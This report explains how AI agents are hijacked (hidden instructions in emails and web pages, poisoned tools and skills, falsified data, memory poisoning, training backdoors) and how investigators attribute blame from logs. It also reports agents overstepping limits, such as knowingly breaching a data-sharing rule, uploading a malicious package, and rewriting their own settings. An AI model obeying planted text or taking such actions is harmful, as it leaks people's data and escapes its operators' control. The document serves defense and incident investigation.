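# Compromised AI agents: establishing what happened and who is responsible

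## Agents, attackers and the parties around them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions over many steps as well as write replies. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, browse the web and move data between systems. An agent acts on what it reads, so an outsider who controls some of that material can sometimes control its actions. Agents also do harm with no outsider involved. After an incident, somebody has to work out whether an outsider controlled the agent, and then who should bear the loss.

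In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs an agent on its support desk. A customer emails to ask why her refund is late and wants the answer copied to her bookkeeper, but the email address she gives belongs to a stranger. The agent reads the email, searches the customer database, and sends that address a spreadsheet with the names, home addresses and payment histories of forty customers.

### What the agent consists of

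The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines one as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. The model is one layer of such a system and on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

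In the retailer's case, the harness first put together the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. It included the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the customer's email. The model then produced a request to search the database. The harness ran the search and added the result to the context, and the model produced a second request, to send mail. The database search and the mail program are the agent's tools. Many agents also have a memory, which is text saved from earlier sessions that the harness loads into later ones, such as a note that this customer likes her bookkeeper copied in. The agent's trace is the record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

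How much damage any of this can do depends on the agent's permissions. The retailer's agent could read every customer's records and write to any address, but it needed neither permission to explain one late refund. According to the Frontier Model Forum, planted text that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions can cause a data leak if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

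### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Conventional software has had a version of this problem for decades. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something else, such as a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the entry into its own command, and the database runs the whole thing. Programs can prevent this completely by sending the command and the surname separately (a "parameterised query"), so that the database never runs the surname as a command. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the comparison at the hardware level. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, but the hardware can refuse to execute the part that holds data.

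Engineers cannot make such a repair in a language model, because the harness joins the retailer's instructions and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the flaw may therefore never be completely fixed. Engineers can wrap the email in labels that mark it as untrusted, and they can train models to give such text less weight. Both measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that labels and warnings are not a hard security boundary, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews the defenses, concludes that they only partly reduce the risk.

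David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. If a model will always be confusable, the sensible response is to limit what it can do. David C passes on a simple rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Under this rule, the retailer's agent could have opened only the customer's own record while reading that customer's email.

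A clean boundary would also often be unwelcome. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. In a fraudulent version the approval is false, but the email need not contain anything that looks like a planted command. A defense that stops the agent from relying on outside text will also stop it from acting on true approvals. They argue informally from this that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. The argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim when it decides. The dilemma is much less severe if the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records.

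After an SQL injection, an investigator can usually point to a known, complete fix that somebody failed to apply. No such fix exists for agent hijacking, so arguments about blame focus instead on how much access the agent had and who granted it.

### Four explanations for one email

Suppose the bookkeeper did not exist, and the customer's email contained a second paragraph, in white type on a white background, telling the assistant that refund audits require an export of recent accounts to the address above. This is *compromise*, in which a third party's input causes the agent to act against the people it should serve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a similar vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the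 user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after they reported it.

In another version of this case, there is no hidden paragraph. The bookkeeper is real, but the customer mistypes the address, and the agent's database search lacks a filter and returns forty accounts instead of one. The agent attaches the file without checking it. In a *mistake* like this, the agent causes harm without realizing it, and no third party steers it.

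In another version, the search worked properly, but the customer complained that other people had got their refunds faster and demanded proof. The retailer's instructions forbade sharing one customer's records with another. In its trace, the agent cited that rule, noted that sending another customer's file would close the ticket, and then sent it. This is *misalignment*, in which an agent takes an action that it knows violates what its user or developer intends.

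*Misuse* is when the agent's own user directs it to do harm. This would be the case if the email was harmless and a support employee told the agent to send the file to a friend's address, disguised as a reply. Whether an incident counts as misuse depends on who counts as the user. Here the employee is the user, and the customer is an outsider whose message is only material for the agent to process. If the retailer had offered a chat window, a customer typing into it would also have been a user, and the same hostile paragraph entered there would count as misuse.

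Three of these terms follow *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans. Structural risk, the paper's fourth area of risk, is harm that arises among many actors with no single agent at fault. The paper has no separate area for hijacking by a third party, but an investigator needs one.

The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knows", which writers use differently. Shah and colleagues apply it to any harmful factor present in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse, even one the model could not put into words. By that standard, a learned bias against some loan applicants is misalignment. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody told the system about the funeral. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI models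 after a harmful action, counts an action as misaligned only if the system knew it violated the user's intent and proceeded. This narrower sense is more useful after an incident because it separates two cases that need different repairs. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that holds risky actions for approval may be enough. An agent that deliberately evades its limits may get around the filter too.

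The email alone cannot show which version happened. The same essay lists ten cases in which a model's alarming behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, a model that fabricated search results had taken the situation for an attack on itself and responded as it had been trained to respond to attacks.

A suspicious sentence in the email also doesn't prove that the sentence caused the agent's mistake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. They gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have replied to any of them. The assistant, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. The neutral emails did contain requests, and some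 mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The gap is more informative than the rates, which are weak evidence about current agents because the model is old. The false claim added about four percentage points to a failure that already happened half the time. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails with the claim and 85.1% of those without it.

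An incident can also have more than one of the four explanations. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet, which looks like a mistake. It was also willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, which Anthropic calls misalignment. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Hijacks can also have mixed explanations. In EchoLeak, the assistant may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues note both possibilities, and public information does not show which is right. They treat an incident as a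 chain of causes, running from design choices through the agent's surroundings to the error itself.

### The parties and what each controls

Several organizations and people had a hand in the retailer's agent before it sent anything.

| Party | In the retailer's case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trained the model | Training, including how well the model resists planted instructions |
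| Agent builder | The firm that sells the support agent | The harness, default instructions and permissions, what the trace records |
| Deployer | The retailer | Which data and tools the agent can reach, which actions need approval, monitoring |
| Tool supplier | The maker of the mail and database connectors | The connector's code, its description, and the form in which it returns results |
| User | The support employee | The task, and any access the employee grants or approves |
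| Attacker | Whoever wrote the hidden paragraph | The planted text |
| Injured third party | The forty customers | Almost nothing |

One company often has several of these roles, most commonly by training a model and selling an agent built on it. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and wants guidance for each party to be based on the layers it directly controls. It also includes the websites and merchants an agent deals with among these parties, since they may be able to detect how much authority the agent has.

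People affected by an agent cannot always see who controls it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose developer uses instructions hidden from the user to make it favor shops that share revenue. The agent is doing what its developer intended at the user's expense, without any outside hijacking or error, and none of the four explanations fits it well. The injured party generally sees the least. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim of a maliciously operated agent observes the harmful exchange but has no direct way to link it to the operator.

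The table omits the agent because it cannot be a defendant. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that courts are unlikely to treat an agent as a legal person, and that an agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that Perplexity's shopping assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The ruling concerned a statute on unauthorized computer access and left Amazon free to try other claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, notes that the court found almost no existing case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

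*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agent" in the common law of agency as a person who acts for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A software agent is not an agent in that sense. California law bars one defense that exploits confusion between the two meanings. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others.

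### Cause and responsibility

After an incident like the retailer's, investigators have to establish what caused the action and who is responsible for it. The cause helps determine who is responsible, since the action may trace back to an attacker's hidden paragraph or to an employee's order. An investigator who gets the cause wrong can hold the wrong party responsible. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tested a log-based method on 64 harmful actions, all caused by hostile text in the agent's memory, and the method attributed every one to the model's own misalignment.

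But much of the second question doesn't depend on the cause. In all four versions, the agent could send forty customers' records to an address nobody at the retailer had checked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that limits on an agent's actions should hold whether manipulation, error or a misaligned objective causes them. A rule against sending customer files to unknown addresses would have stopped the agent in every version, and the retailer or the builder could have set it without knowing the cause in advance.

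Even if the trace proved that the hidden paragraph caused the leak, that would not settle how much of the loss the builder and the retailer should each pay for. The attacker is at fault but probably out of reach. The builder and the retailer could each have prevented the leak, but the builder's harness passed invisible text to the model, and the retailer had given an agent that reads strangers' mail access to its whole customer database.

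## How an agent is taken over

A hidden paragraph like the one in the retailer's email is the best-known way to turn an agent against the people it serves. An outsider can also plant hostile text in a tool the agent uses, falsify a record it relies on, leave a note in its memory, or corrupt the data used to train its model. Each route needs a different kind of access, and the harm may follow within seconds or months later. The routes also leave different evidence, since the agent's trace may contain a hidden paragraph but not a corrupted training example.

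### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in their 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker can steer a model through material it retrieves, without ever talking to the model, and demonstrated attacks such as data theft on deployed systems.

An attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will later read, such as a web page, a shared document, a calendar invitation or someone's inbox. The attacker puts an instruction there, often in a form that people can't see. When a user later gives the agent an ordinary task that involves reading this material, the model treats the instruction as part of the task.

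OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own testing of the agent built into its web browser. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and while working on it the agent came across a hostile email in the user's inbox. Instead of writing the reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

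The effect usually comes in the same session, soon after the agent reads the planted text. If the harness logs everything that enters the context, the trace will show the text, where it came from and what the agent did next. The finished work may not reveal the attack, because an agent can follow the planted instruction and still complete the user's task. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a prerequisite of the task and carried out both. They completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

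INFUSE is a set of 40 realistic computing jobs that agents carry out in isolated environments. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack, such as an instruction to upload a private key, in the files and other material that the agents would meet. An attack counted as a success only if it influenced what the agent did. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defenses, the average success rate was 19.6% according to another language model that judged records of the runs, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for concrete damage.

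Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but its runs hit a spending cap before they finished, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the figure as evidence of robustness. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 followed the planted text in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. The judge may also have undercounted compromises. For GPT-5.4, the automatic checks found damage in 19.6% of runs, well above the judge's 12.6%, and a comparison with human raters showed that the judge tended to miss compromises.

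All these rates come from one very simple harness, which gives the model a command line and little else. The researchers replayed 456 cases in which an attack had worked there, using two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the attack worked again in 102 of them. Part of that drop may be chance, since an attack that succeeded once in the original harness would not succeed there every time. Still, a success rate describes a model doing particular work in a particular harness, so an investigator can't assume it holds for a different agent.

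An attacker can also keep trying. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface, with the model's extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 98% after twenty attempts. Attacks therefore probably succeeded quickly in some test situations and failed in others however often the attacker tried.

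A developer's next model may be worse at blocking prompt injection. An analysis published by the Norwegian research institute Simula found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable safety regressions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which entrants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks and succeeded against all 13 models.

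### Poisoned tools and skills

In tool poisoning, the attacker supplies a component that the agent depends on, such as a connector to an outside service, a plugin, or a "skill" (a short file of guidance for one kind of work). The attacker has to either publish the component and get somebody to install it, or take over one that people already use. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, note that popular marketplaces often lack strong security vetting, and that some agents search public collections and install skills themselves.

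A poisoned component can affect an agent before the agent uses it. The harness loads the component's name and description into the context so that the model knows it is available, and hostile text in the description can influence the model from then on. If the agent calls the component, the component's code runs and its output also enters the context. Attackers can also write descriptions that make an agent more likely to use the component. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the American agency CISA and four other security agencies, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

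Text that a harness loads into an agent's context can carry more authority than a web page would. To limit injection, developers label each part of the context with a role and train models to favor the higher roles when instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so text that a tool fetches, such as a web page, ranks last. Li and colleagues examined 12 popular harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cline (attacked in February 2026), and confirmed 282 sources of text that the harnesses load into the context. Text from 183 of those sources enters in the system role. In most of the harnesses, this includes the descriptions of skills, which strangers may have written. If an attacker wrote a description, training the model to favor higher roles helps the attacker, because the harness has given that text the highest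 role.

An investigator can find a component's hostile description if the trace includes the opening context. Harm done by the component's own code is harder to see, because the model only requested a tool and received a result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

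### False data that contains no instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent by changing the data it relies on, without giving it any instructions. Suppose somebody has changed the bookkeeper's address in the retailer's own customer database. The agent looks up the address and sends the refund details there. Its reasoning is sound, and a filter that searches for planted commands will not detect the attack, because the attack uses none.

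The attacker needs to control a source that the agent treats as factual. That is difficult if the source is a company database and easy if it is the open web. The harm comes when the agent next relies on the attacker's false entry, which may be long after the attacker made the change. The agent's trace will contain the entry but no sign that it is false, so an investigator must compare it with a separate record, such as the database's edit history.

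*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a post by the security company Zscaler's research team, describes a real site that relied partly on this method. The site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its metadata, the structured description a site gives search engines, falsely named DeBank's real domain as the publisher. Zscaler showed the page to 26 models and asked which addresses they could trust. None accepted the fake site when they also had the official one to compare it with. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

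The page also contained hidden instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the false metadata. But as with the forged travel approval, the models were much safer when they had a genuine source to check.

### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning often begins as an ordinary indirect injection. The attacker plants an instruction to save something, for instance as a standing preference, and the agent writes it to a file that the harness loads into later sessions. The attacker needs no access to the memory itself, only an agent that reads the instruction and has permission to write to its own memory.

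Li and colleagues use the term "context privilege escalation" for the general pattern in which text moves from a source with little authority or a short life to one with more authority or a longer life. A tool's output normally disappears when the session ends, but if the agent copies it into a memory file, it can return in every session on that project, or in every project on that user's machine. It may also return in a higher role than it first had.

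To measure how often this works, they built an automated tester that listed 1,761 possible paths of this kind across the 12 harnesses, including paths into settings and skills as well as memory. For each path, it ran the agent with a planted instruction to copy some text into the more privileged source. It then deleted the original instruction and started the agent again on an unrelated task, such as summarizing a project. The copied text was an instruction to do something harmless and visible, like adding a tag to the reply. With GPT-5.5, the text reached the later session on 1,315 paths, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034.

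Nearly three in five is a share of paths, not the chance that a given attack will succeed. In the test, the attacker already controls the starting point, and gaining that control would often be the hard part. But the planted instructions came from a simple template, and Li and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do better. The makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions intended to reduce the problem.

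Attacks through an agent's memory are hard to investigate because the text is planted in one session and causes harm in a later one. The trace of the harmful session shows a line loaded from memory, which looks like a preference the user once expressed. The web page or email that put it there appears only in an older trace, if anyone kept it, and the page may have changed since.

### Backdoors from poisoned training data

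A model can also be compromised during training, before it is used in an agent. Developers train models on large collections of text, much of it from the public web, and then refine them on smaller sets of examples. An attacker who gets material into either set can try to teach the model a hidden rule, called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its context, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Poisoning the training data can also work without a trigger. The joint guidance from Australia and its partners describes corrupted training data that degrades or biases an agent's decisions in general.

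The attacker has to influence the training data, either by publishing pages that a developer collects or by tampering with a dataset that the developer gets from someone else. The attacker does not need access to the deployer, but something still has to deliver the trigger that sets off the harmful action. The effect may appear months after training, and in every product that uses the model. The trace would show the trigger and the harmful action, but no instruction connecting them. An investigator could easily mistake this for misalignment, and would have to examine the model and its training data to show otherwise.

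### Attempts observed and losses confirmed

Attackers are already trying indirect injection on the open web, but it is hard to show that they have gained anything by it. Google searched for phrases typical of planted instructions in monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages at a time. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged naturally on its page, and people reviewed the results.

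Most of the initial matches were false positives, many of them articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, requests to AI summarizers, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were instructions to delete the files on the user's machine. Google found little sophistication in these and thought many were experiments by individual site owners.

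The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the page counts, so the growth may be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a crawl of public pages can't detect attacks sent by email. More importantly for an investigator, the scan counted pages that carried hostile text, whether or not any agent read it.

The second site that Zscaler investigated was designed to get money from agents. Its creators disguised it as documentation for a Python package and used hidden text and metadata to tell agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real funds. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

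The site also accepted cryptocurrency. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't have proved that an agent made it, because the page showed human visitors the same demand. Somebody tried to defraud agents with a method that works on some models, but Zscaler identified no user who lost money to it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nonetheless lists financial losses and classes the harm as realized. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will overstate the confirmed damage.

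### What defenses achieve

Developers try to train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, a language model that writes a hostile text, tests it on the browser agent in a simulation, and revises it based on the response. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. The attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, and it has found strategies that the company's human testers missed. OpenAI hasn't published success rates from before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. This training also covers only attacks that somebody has found and others similar enough to them.

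Other defenses work on the text before or as it reaches the model. Nguyen and colleagues compared five of them on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they chose because undefended agents did especially badly on them.

| Defense | How it works | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | A separate model screens for unsafe text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | A separate model screens for unsafe text | 43.8% |
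| Paraphrasing | Software rewords material before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | The harness labels each piece of material with its source | 25.7% |
| Added warnings | The agent's instructions tell it not to obey planted text | 14.3% |

The two screening models did poorly, probably because their makers designed them to detect harmful conversations, and a command in a configuration file looks nothing like one. Filters that search for known phrases have a more basic weakness because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Google's search shows that a phrase filter strict enough to be useful would also block a great many articles about security.

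Labels and warnings helped much more and added almost no overhead, but their effect on useful work varied widely between models. With the warnings, Gemma-3-12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer of its tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 points more. The attacks also came from a fixed set, so the 14.3% doesn't show how well the warnings would work against someone who kept rewriting the attack until it succeeded.

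Narrow permissions limit the damage when these measures fail. David C recommends that designers assume the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call, and then restrict those tools with ordinary software whose rules no wording can change. The joint guidance adds that the software should check permissions at every action, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if it checks only at startup. The agent must also be unable to loosen its own limits. In ten of the 12 harnesses that Li and colleagues studied, the agent could rewrite its own settings once the user had turned off step-by-step approval.

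Permissions can't prevent harm from actions they allow. An agent allowed to buy software, for example, can buy a fake license. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within typical spending limits for agents and avoid fraud alerts. A deployer could require a person to approve every purchase, but that person would have to recognize a $3 fraud that looks like a routine expense.

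### Whether the flaw can be eliminated

OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to the scams and social engineering that people face online. Adam Gavish of Google's security team similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that it isn't a technical problem that one solves before moving on. Both companies sell agents, so their admission of a lasting weakness is more credible than a promise of safety would be, though it also benefits them by lowering what customers can expect.

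Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the flaw may never be completely fixed. That argument rests on how current models work, so a new kind of model might in principle avoid the problem. OpenAI's comparison with scams gives less reason for hope, because people can tell instructions from information and fraudsters still deceive them. The false DeBank metadata is closer to that kind of deception, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not have stopped it.

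The joint guidance from CISA and its partners treats prompt injection as a vulnerability that agents inherit from their underlying language models. The six agencies tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than the advice of David C, who suggests only that a system unable to tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. By the agencies' standard, the retailer should not have connected its support agent to forty customers' payment histories, however well the agent resisted hidden text.

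## What records exist and whom they can identify

After the retailer's agent emails forty customers' records to a stranger, an investigator has to rebuild what was in the agent's context when it sent the email. The retailer and the AI company each hold some of that material, and the rest may be on a web page that its owner can edit at any time. Even a complete trace covers only the agent's own session. If a victim doesn't know whose agent caused the harm, or an employee denies having approved the email, investigators need records that the agent did not write.

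### What to preserve

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for deciding which records to look for. It follows aviation accident investigation, where investigators trace a crew's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organization.

System factors are an agent's lasting features: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and harness. One example is a harness that passes invisible text to the model. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, excessive tool access or a hostile email. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The retailer's agent might have missed that its search returned forty accounts, or noticed the number but not connected it to the customer's request. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify visible behavior, without assuming that an agent thinks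 like a person.

One incident can involve every kind of factor, and different parties can fix different ones. After a prompt injection, for example, the builder can filter inputs better and the deployer can block the hostile site.

Testing the framework's hypotheses requires records. In the EchoLeak case, public information doesn't show why Microsoft's assistant obeyed the hidden instructions. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would need logs of what the assistant read and wrote, its reasoning traces, and documentation of Microsoft's defenses and the later fix. Even when reasoning traces survive, they need careful interpretation, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

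In a deployment like the retailer's, the necessary records sit with several parties, and each can disappear in its own way.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | Agent builder or deployer; the model developer may log the same text | The retention period ends, or the harness replaces old text with a summary |
| Versions and settings of the model and system prompt | Model developer, agent builder | An update replaces them and nobody keeps a change log |
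| Retrieved documents and web pages | Deployer or the page's owner | The owner edits or deletes the page |
| Tool descriptions and replies | Tool supplier, agent builder | The supplier changes the tool, or the log cuts off long replies |
| Memory | Agent builder, deployer or user | The agent overwrites it |
| Permissions | Deployer, user | Somebody tightens them after the incident without saving the old settings |
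| Approvals | Agent builder, or a separate authorization service | The log keeps a click but not what the person saw |
| Snapshots of files and accounts | Deployer, user or outside service | Nobody takes one before the agent makes its changes |

Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues recommend leaving some of it out of incident reports. A report should identify the exact model, system version and tools, and include logs with personal details removed. Developers and deployers should store the complete inputs and outputs of every component, along with change logs, and share them with investigators on request. A severe incident may justify giving investigators access to the model itself, in the same version and environment, so that they can rerun the incident.

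This plan can fail because developers may keep records only briefly or not at all. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A hostile line planted in an agent's memory could easily cause harm after 30 days, when the developer may have already deleted the session that put it there. The retailer would then depend on its own copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default retention period, extend it when an investigation begins, and keep records longer for agents that do risky work such as making purchases.

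An agent can also lose information during a session. When a conversation outgrows the model's context limit, the harness condenses the older part into a summary, a step known as compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compaction can drop constraints and identifiers. An agent that shares customers' records after compaction dropped the rule against it has made a mistake, but if the rule was still in its context, sharing them may be misalignment. An investigator can tell which happened only if somebody kept the context from before and after the compaction.

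The same paper proposes tracking the movement of information by making a small record whenever the agent reads something new, the harness compacts the context, or the agent passes work to another agent. Each record would hold details such as the information's source and a hash, a short code that is computed from the content and changes if the content does. At 512 bytes each, a thousand records would take up about half a megabyte. But nobody can rebuild a document from its hash, so somebody would also have to pay to store the documents.

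### What a log can prove

The harness writes most of the trace and can make mistakes. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records from coding harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader. All but two came from one harness, SWE-agent. Many of its faulty records lacked tool calls that the model had requested in parallel. SWE-agent also stored some of its own messages as if the model had written them.

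The same work tested software added to deliberately report a failed check as passed, both to the model and in the record. Comparing the reported result with a separate log of operating-system activity exposed the falsification in all 11 runs where it took effect and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. The agent's own record could not have exposed it, because the agent had received the same false result.

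Someone may alter a log after the incident. Hash chaining makes this detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft internet standard that chains agents' logs this way and allows digital signatures, which show that the holder of a particular key signed an entry.

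According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), registering a record's hash with an outside service can show that the record existed at that time and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't automatically show who wrote the record, whether anyone authorized the action it describes, or whether its contents are true. If a tool returns false data and the harness logs it accurately, the hash will still be valid.

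A chain also gives little protection against the company that runs it. An operator who controls the log and the signing key can change an entry and recompute all the later ones. *Janus* (2026) presents a signed log for agents and states that its design can't detect a compromised logger. Known remedies are to have independent witnesses sign the log's current state, or to publish its latest hash where the operator can't change it. Neither reveals an action that nobody logged.

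*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats completeness and integrity as separate questions. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through.

Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm that says a person approves every external email. Under the firm's policy, any email with an attachment needs a prior grant, issued by an authorization server, that names the recipient and the file's hash. The agent keeps its own log, the server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, the three logs match and show that a user approved that file for that recipient and the gateway delivered it four seconds later. For another, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the server holds no grant. That email disproves the firm's claim, provided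 the server's log is complete. For a third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so Zhao calls the email undecidable. Whether such a gap should count against the firm or the injured person depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Logging everything a standard requires may not be enough either. One draft standard that Zhao examined lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show that the retailer's agent sent an email, but not who received it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, likewise doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

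### When an AI tool reads the logs

An agent's trace can be too long for a person to read, so investigators are likely to use language models to reconstruct incidents. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a tool's findings are supported by the evidence it was given.

Researchers took 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents had been told to explain each action and cite the inputs they relied on by labels such as "in-3". Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the logs to find where a value such as an account number had appeared earlier, and which of those places the agent had cited.

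To answer the question about citations, a reader may need a key that links "in-3" to a record. The researchers sometimes withheld this key, and without it the only justified answer in 28 of the 64 cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Reader | Key | Supported answers | Justified refusals | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
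| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet found every earlier location of the value, then usually guessed which one the agent had cited. In one case, a bill contained the account number that the agent later paid. Sonnet correctly named the bill as the cited source, but the log didn't establish that without the key. An evaluation that checked only the answer would have marked this one correct. An investigator couldn't tell Sonnet's 22 correct guesses from its four wrong ones.

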